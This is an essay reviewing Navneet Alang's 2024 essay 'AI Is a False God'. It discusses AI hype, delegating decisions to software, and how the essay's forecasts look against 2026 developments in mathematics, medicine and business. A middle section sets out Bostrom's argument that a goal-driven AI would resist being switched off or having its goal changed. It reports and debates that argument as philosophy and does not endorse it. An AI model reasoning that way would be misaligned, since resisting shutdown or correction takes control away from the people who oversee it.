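The Walrus commissioned *AI Is a False God* (Alang, 2024) as its O'Hagan Essay on Public Affairs, an annual research-based piece on the economic, social and political state of Canada. Peter and Sarah O'Hagan fund the series in honour of Peter's late father, Richard. The magazine published the essay on 29 May 2024. The Guardian's Audio Long Read podcast carries it under the title *No god in the machine*.

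The commission allowed more reporting than his columns usually contain. In March 2024 he spent two days at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, on a tour the company arranged for journalists from around the world. He mentions the plentiful meals and a hotel that most writers couldn't afford, so readers can judge whether the hospitality influenced him. He also interviewed scholars of cognitive science, philosophy, animal minds and psychoanalysis.

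Alang opens with Arthur C. Clarke's short story "The Nine Billion Names of God". Monks in Tibet believe God will end the universe once they have written out all his names. The job would take 15,000 years by hand, so they bring in two sceptical engineers with a computer, which finishes it in three months. As the engineers ride down the mountain, the stars go out. Alang thinks some of the fascination with AI comes from a similar hope that a computer can be a shortcut to ultimate meaning.

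### The argument

Alang asked ChatGPT for a story about a cloud that is sad because the sun is out. It wrote about Nimbus, a cloud who finds a corner of the sky and makes peace with the sunshine. Alang doesn't call the story good, but he was surprised by how human it seemed. Robin Zebrowski, a cognitive scientist at Beloit College in Wisconsin, told him that people assume fluent software has a mind because, until now, everything they had met that truly used language had one. Nobody knows exactly how the models work, which adds to the mystery. Leif Weatherby of New York University attributes this to scale, since a model processes more permutations of data than one person could follow.

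ChatGPT was just as fluent when it was wrong. When Alang asked it for a biography of himself, it said he was born in India and had a journalism degree from Carleton. He was born in the UK and has an English degree from York. Alang concludes that the program prioritized the form of the answer over its content. Carleton has a well-known journalism school, so it is a likely place for a Canadian columnist to have studied. A system that predicts likely text will tend to make such mistakes when it has little information about a person.

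Alang takes seriously the possibility that people, like AI, think by recombining patterns. He cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argued that each word gets its meaning from other words, as in a dictionary. Raphaël Millière, who works on consciousness and AI at Macquarie University in Sydney, gives the example of a pet fish. People form the idea by combining "pet" and "fish", keeping some features of each and dropping others. Kristin Andrews, who studies animal intelligence at York University, says that animals remember how to get food and recognise one another without necessarily being self-aware. Alang accepts that AI may count as intelligent in that limited sense.

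Alang thinks AI lacks a body and the desires that come with one. Zebrowski thinks the body affects what people think about and why, and that putting a program into a robot's head wouldn't reproduce that influence. Alang extends the point to morality. He says people who try to fix an economic crisis or fight racism act from a sense of obligation to others. A model can learn from billions of examples without being able to judge whether any of them is good.

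He then asks how much a more intelligent machine would help. One project in *AI for Good*, a book Microsoft offered its visitors, used machine learning to find the best places for solar panels in India. Alang finds this encouraging, but he thinks money, political will and entrenched interests are bigger obstacles to solar power than ignorance. Homelessness falls when there are more and cheaper homes, but for social and political reasons, governments struggle to provide them. He says much the same about climate change and the toxic drug crisis. The writer Evgeny Morozov uses the term tech solutionism for the habit of treating social and political problems as ones that technology can fix. Alang's most extreme example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem.

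Homelessness is a good example for Alang's argument, and a stronger one than solar power. Technology can't replace a political decision, but it can make one much easier. Engineers have made solar panels far cheaper over the years, so adopting them takes less money and less political will.

Alang admired several things he saw at Microsoft. Saqib Shaikh, who is blind, demonstrated SeeingAI, an app that describes whatever is in front of a phone's camera, such as a red soda can on a green desk. Alang also welcomes the use of AI to scan for tumours and preserve dying languages, and expects "fascinating, useful results" in biology and physics. But much of what AI seemed to do best was office work, such as reconciling accounts, summarising meetings and sorting emails. He suspects that people who save time this way will be given more work.

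Alang thinks the main danger is that people believe the software is intelligent and therefore hand social and political decisions to it. He repeats his earlier examples of credit scores and hiring, and adds Lavender, a system that Israel used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets for air strikes, including in their homes. According to +972 Magazine, which Alang cites, many of the attacks killed civilians.

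### The subject supposed to know

Alang developed his explanation for this trust in a conversation with Todd McGowan, who works on film, philosophy and psychoanalysis at the University of Vermont. McGowan pointed him to Jacques Lacan's idea of the "subject supposed to know", a figure who gives people certainty because they assume the figure holds the truth. In psychoanalysis, this figure is the analyst. Patients assume the analyst already knows what their symptoms mean, and the assumption affects them whether or not it is correct.

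Teachers, clergy, experts and political leaders have done something similar for society. Alang thinks people now doubt many of these authorities, along with religion, liberalism and democracy, and he cites conspiracy theories and the anti-vaccine movement as signs. A chatbot that answers every question confidently can look like a replacement for them.

Alang offers little evidence for this attractive idea. If he is right, the people who trust institutions least should rely on chatbots most, but he doesn't check whether they do. They might distrust the companies that make chatbots just as much. His own reporting also suggests a more ordinary explanation, that people use AI because it is useful. Someone can want a program to sort their email without having lost faith in the clergy. Even in the case of Lavender, an army may simply want to find more targets faster. The theory fits better when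 people ask a chatbot what is true, or when investors expect a superintelligence to solve problems that politics hasn't.

The Clarke story is also an awkward parable for an essay against hype. Alang reads it as a warning that the monks, by speeding up a painstaking devotion, erased the act of faith that had sustained them. But the monks were right about the names, despite the engineers' scepticism. The computer had no desires and did exactly what its users asked, yet it helped to end the universe, which is quite close to what people who fear superintelligence have in mind.

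### Bostrom's case for existential risk

Alang takes his main example of that fear from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips realises that humans might switch it off or use up resources it needs, so it treats them as an obstacle. Alang summarises this fairly but later says that the threat of AI isn't really a machine that "offhandedly kills humanity".

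Bostrom had already set out the reasoning in more detail in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

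His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The sand-counter can count more sand if it still exists tomorrow, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because without that goal it would count less sand.

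Alang's point that AI lacks a body, human desires and a moral sense doesn't rebut this argument, because Bostrom assumes much the same. He warns against expecting human motives in a machine, and thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human values.

Andrews's remark that nothing suggests AI has a will or desires comes closer to an answer, since a system without goals would have none to protect. But in Bostrom's sense, a machine can have a goal without anything resembling human beliefs or desires, as long as it steers reliably towards an outcome. Companies already use AI agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, so these systems have goals in a weak sense. It is less clear that they have the lasting final goals Bostrom describes, and Alang doesn't pursue the question.

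Alang could also reply with his complaint that technologists imagine intelligence as a superpower they can keep increasing. If a brilliant machine couldn't get solar panels past entrenched interests, it might not be able to overpower humanity either. I think this is a reasonable ground for doubt, but a limited one, because building homes requires many people to cooperate for years, while someone can do a great deal of damage without anyone's agreement.

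The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's paper is about which minds are possible and doesn't address how likely developers are to build a dangerous one. A reader could accept both of the paper's theses and still think the risk is small.

Alang mostly sets aside Bostrom's question of what a superintelligence would do and asks why people want one and what they are already giving up to ordinary software. His questions deserve answers whether or not Bostrom is right, but he writes as if the threat he describes replaced Bostrom's. The two threats could easily make each other worse, because the more decisions people hand to software, the more harm a system with the wrong goal could do.

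### The forecasts, two and a half years on

At the end of the essay, Alang imagines stepping outside in ten or twenty years with an AI assistant whispering in his ear. The sidewalk still has cracks, traffic is probably still a mess, and, unlike in Clarke's story, the sky is still full of stars. He writes that AI will be more advanced and perhaps will "finally write a decent essay", but its errors and biases probably won't be solved and life will go on "only slightly differently". He was describing 2034 to 2044, so evidence from 2026 can only show which way things are going.

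AI models have gone further in mathematics than the essay would lead readers to expect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he discovered it working with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) explains that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

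Alang saw AI's promise in data sets too large for humans to handle. The Riemann hypothesis was a different sort of problem, which mathematicians couldn't solve because nobody had the right ideas. A proof also can't succeed just by looking right, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. This helps explain how AI can prove a famous theorem when ChatGPT had got Alang's university wrong, since nothing in ChatGPT checked the claim about Carleton before he read it. His worry about confident mistakes is therefore likely to last longest in subjects where checking is slow or expensive.

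Alang also likens AI to Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything with "42". The proof makes that comparison newly relevant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Unlike Adams's characters, though, they knew exactly what they were asking, and they checked Claude's work rather than treating it as a subject supposed to know.

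Medicine is a harder test of Alang's claim that the world's big problems don't come from a lack of intelligence. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports these results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
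| 304 very difficult published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists or teams would usually handle the hardest cases. The patients were simulated, though Microsoft has begun a study with real ones at a Boston hospital. Even so, medical expertise is scarce. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that Dominic King, a Microsoft vice president for health, called the growing gap between demand for it and its supply the biggest problem in providing care. King has a product to promote, but a shortage of expertise is a shortage of intelligence in a fairly literal sense. Alang's argument applies again once the tool works, because someone still has to decide who gets it and who pays.

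The same figures partly support his forecast about errors. MAI-DxO was wrong in about one in six of the hardest cases and one in five of the emergencies. The doctors were wrong more often, so AI's mistakes alone don't settle whether to use it. His view on bias also has some support. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai found that common prediction models can worsen the bias in their data, although they studied reoffending scores, not chatbots.

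Alang's prediction of modest change looks strongest in business. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. In the 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but about half that share reported in 2026 that it had.

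Individual workers were more positive, with 80% saying AI had made them more productive, though people are not always good judges of their own productivity. Among middle managers and staff without management duties, 47% reported at least one strain from using AI, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. The listed strains included stress, mental fatigue and pressure to take on more work, as Alang had suspected in 2024.

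However, flat profits don't prove that little has changed. If every company in an industry becomes more productive, competition can lead them to pass the savings on to customers, so profits stay the same. Nearly a third of respondents also said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools, which already goes beyond sorting emails.

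Part of the difficulty is that "only slightly differently" is vague. Cracked sidewalks and bad traffic would survive almost any change in technology. Someone could have made the same forecast about the internet in 1995, yet Alang thinks the internet destabilised democracy and truth. He also writes that AI is probably one of the rare technologies, like the printing press, that change how people conceive of themselves and reality. It is hard to see how such a technology could leave life only slightly different.

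Other claims in the essay are about value, so benchmarks can't settle them. Alang thinks people crave art made by humans because they care what another person feels about having a body and living in the world. A survey could measure how many people share this preference, but a beautifully written AI novel wouldn't show that they were wrong to have it. His objection is to art that AI makes on its own. The Walrus illustrated his essay with a picture that the designer Marian Bantjes made in Midjourney, an image generator, by combining twenty images chosen from hundreds, and his argument doesn't exclude that picture from being art.

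Alang's claim that AI can't tell people what is good is partly factual. Chatbots give moral verdicts when asked, and researchers can measure how often people agree with those verdicts. But he thinks moral judgement comes from subjectivity, dignity and desire, and high agreement wouldn't show that a program had any of these.

Better AI may make his question about delegation more pressing, because people have more reason to hand decisions to software that is usually right. Alang's example is the self-driving car. Engineers can find out whether AI drives safely, but a city would still have to decide whether it wants fewer cars.
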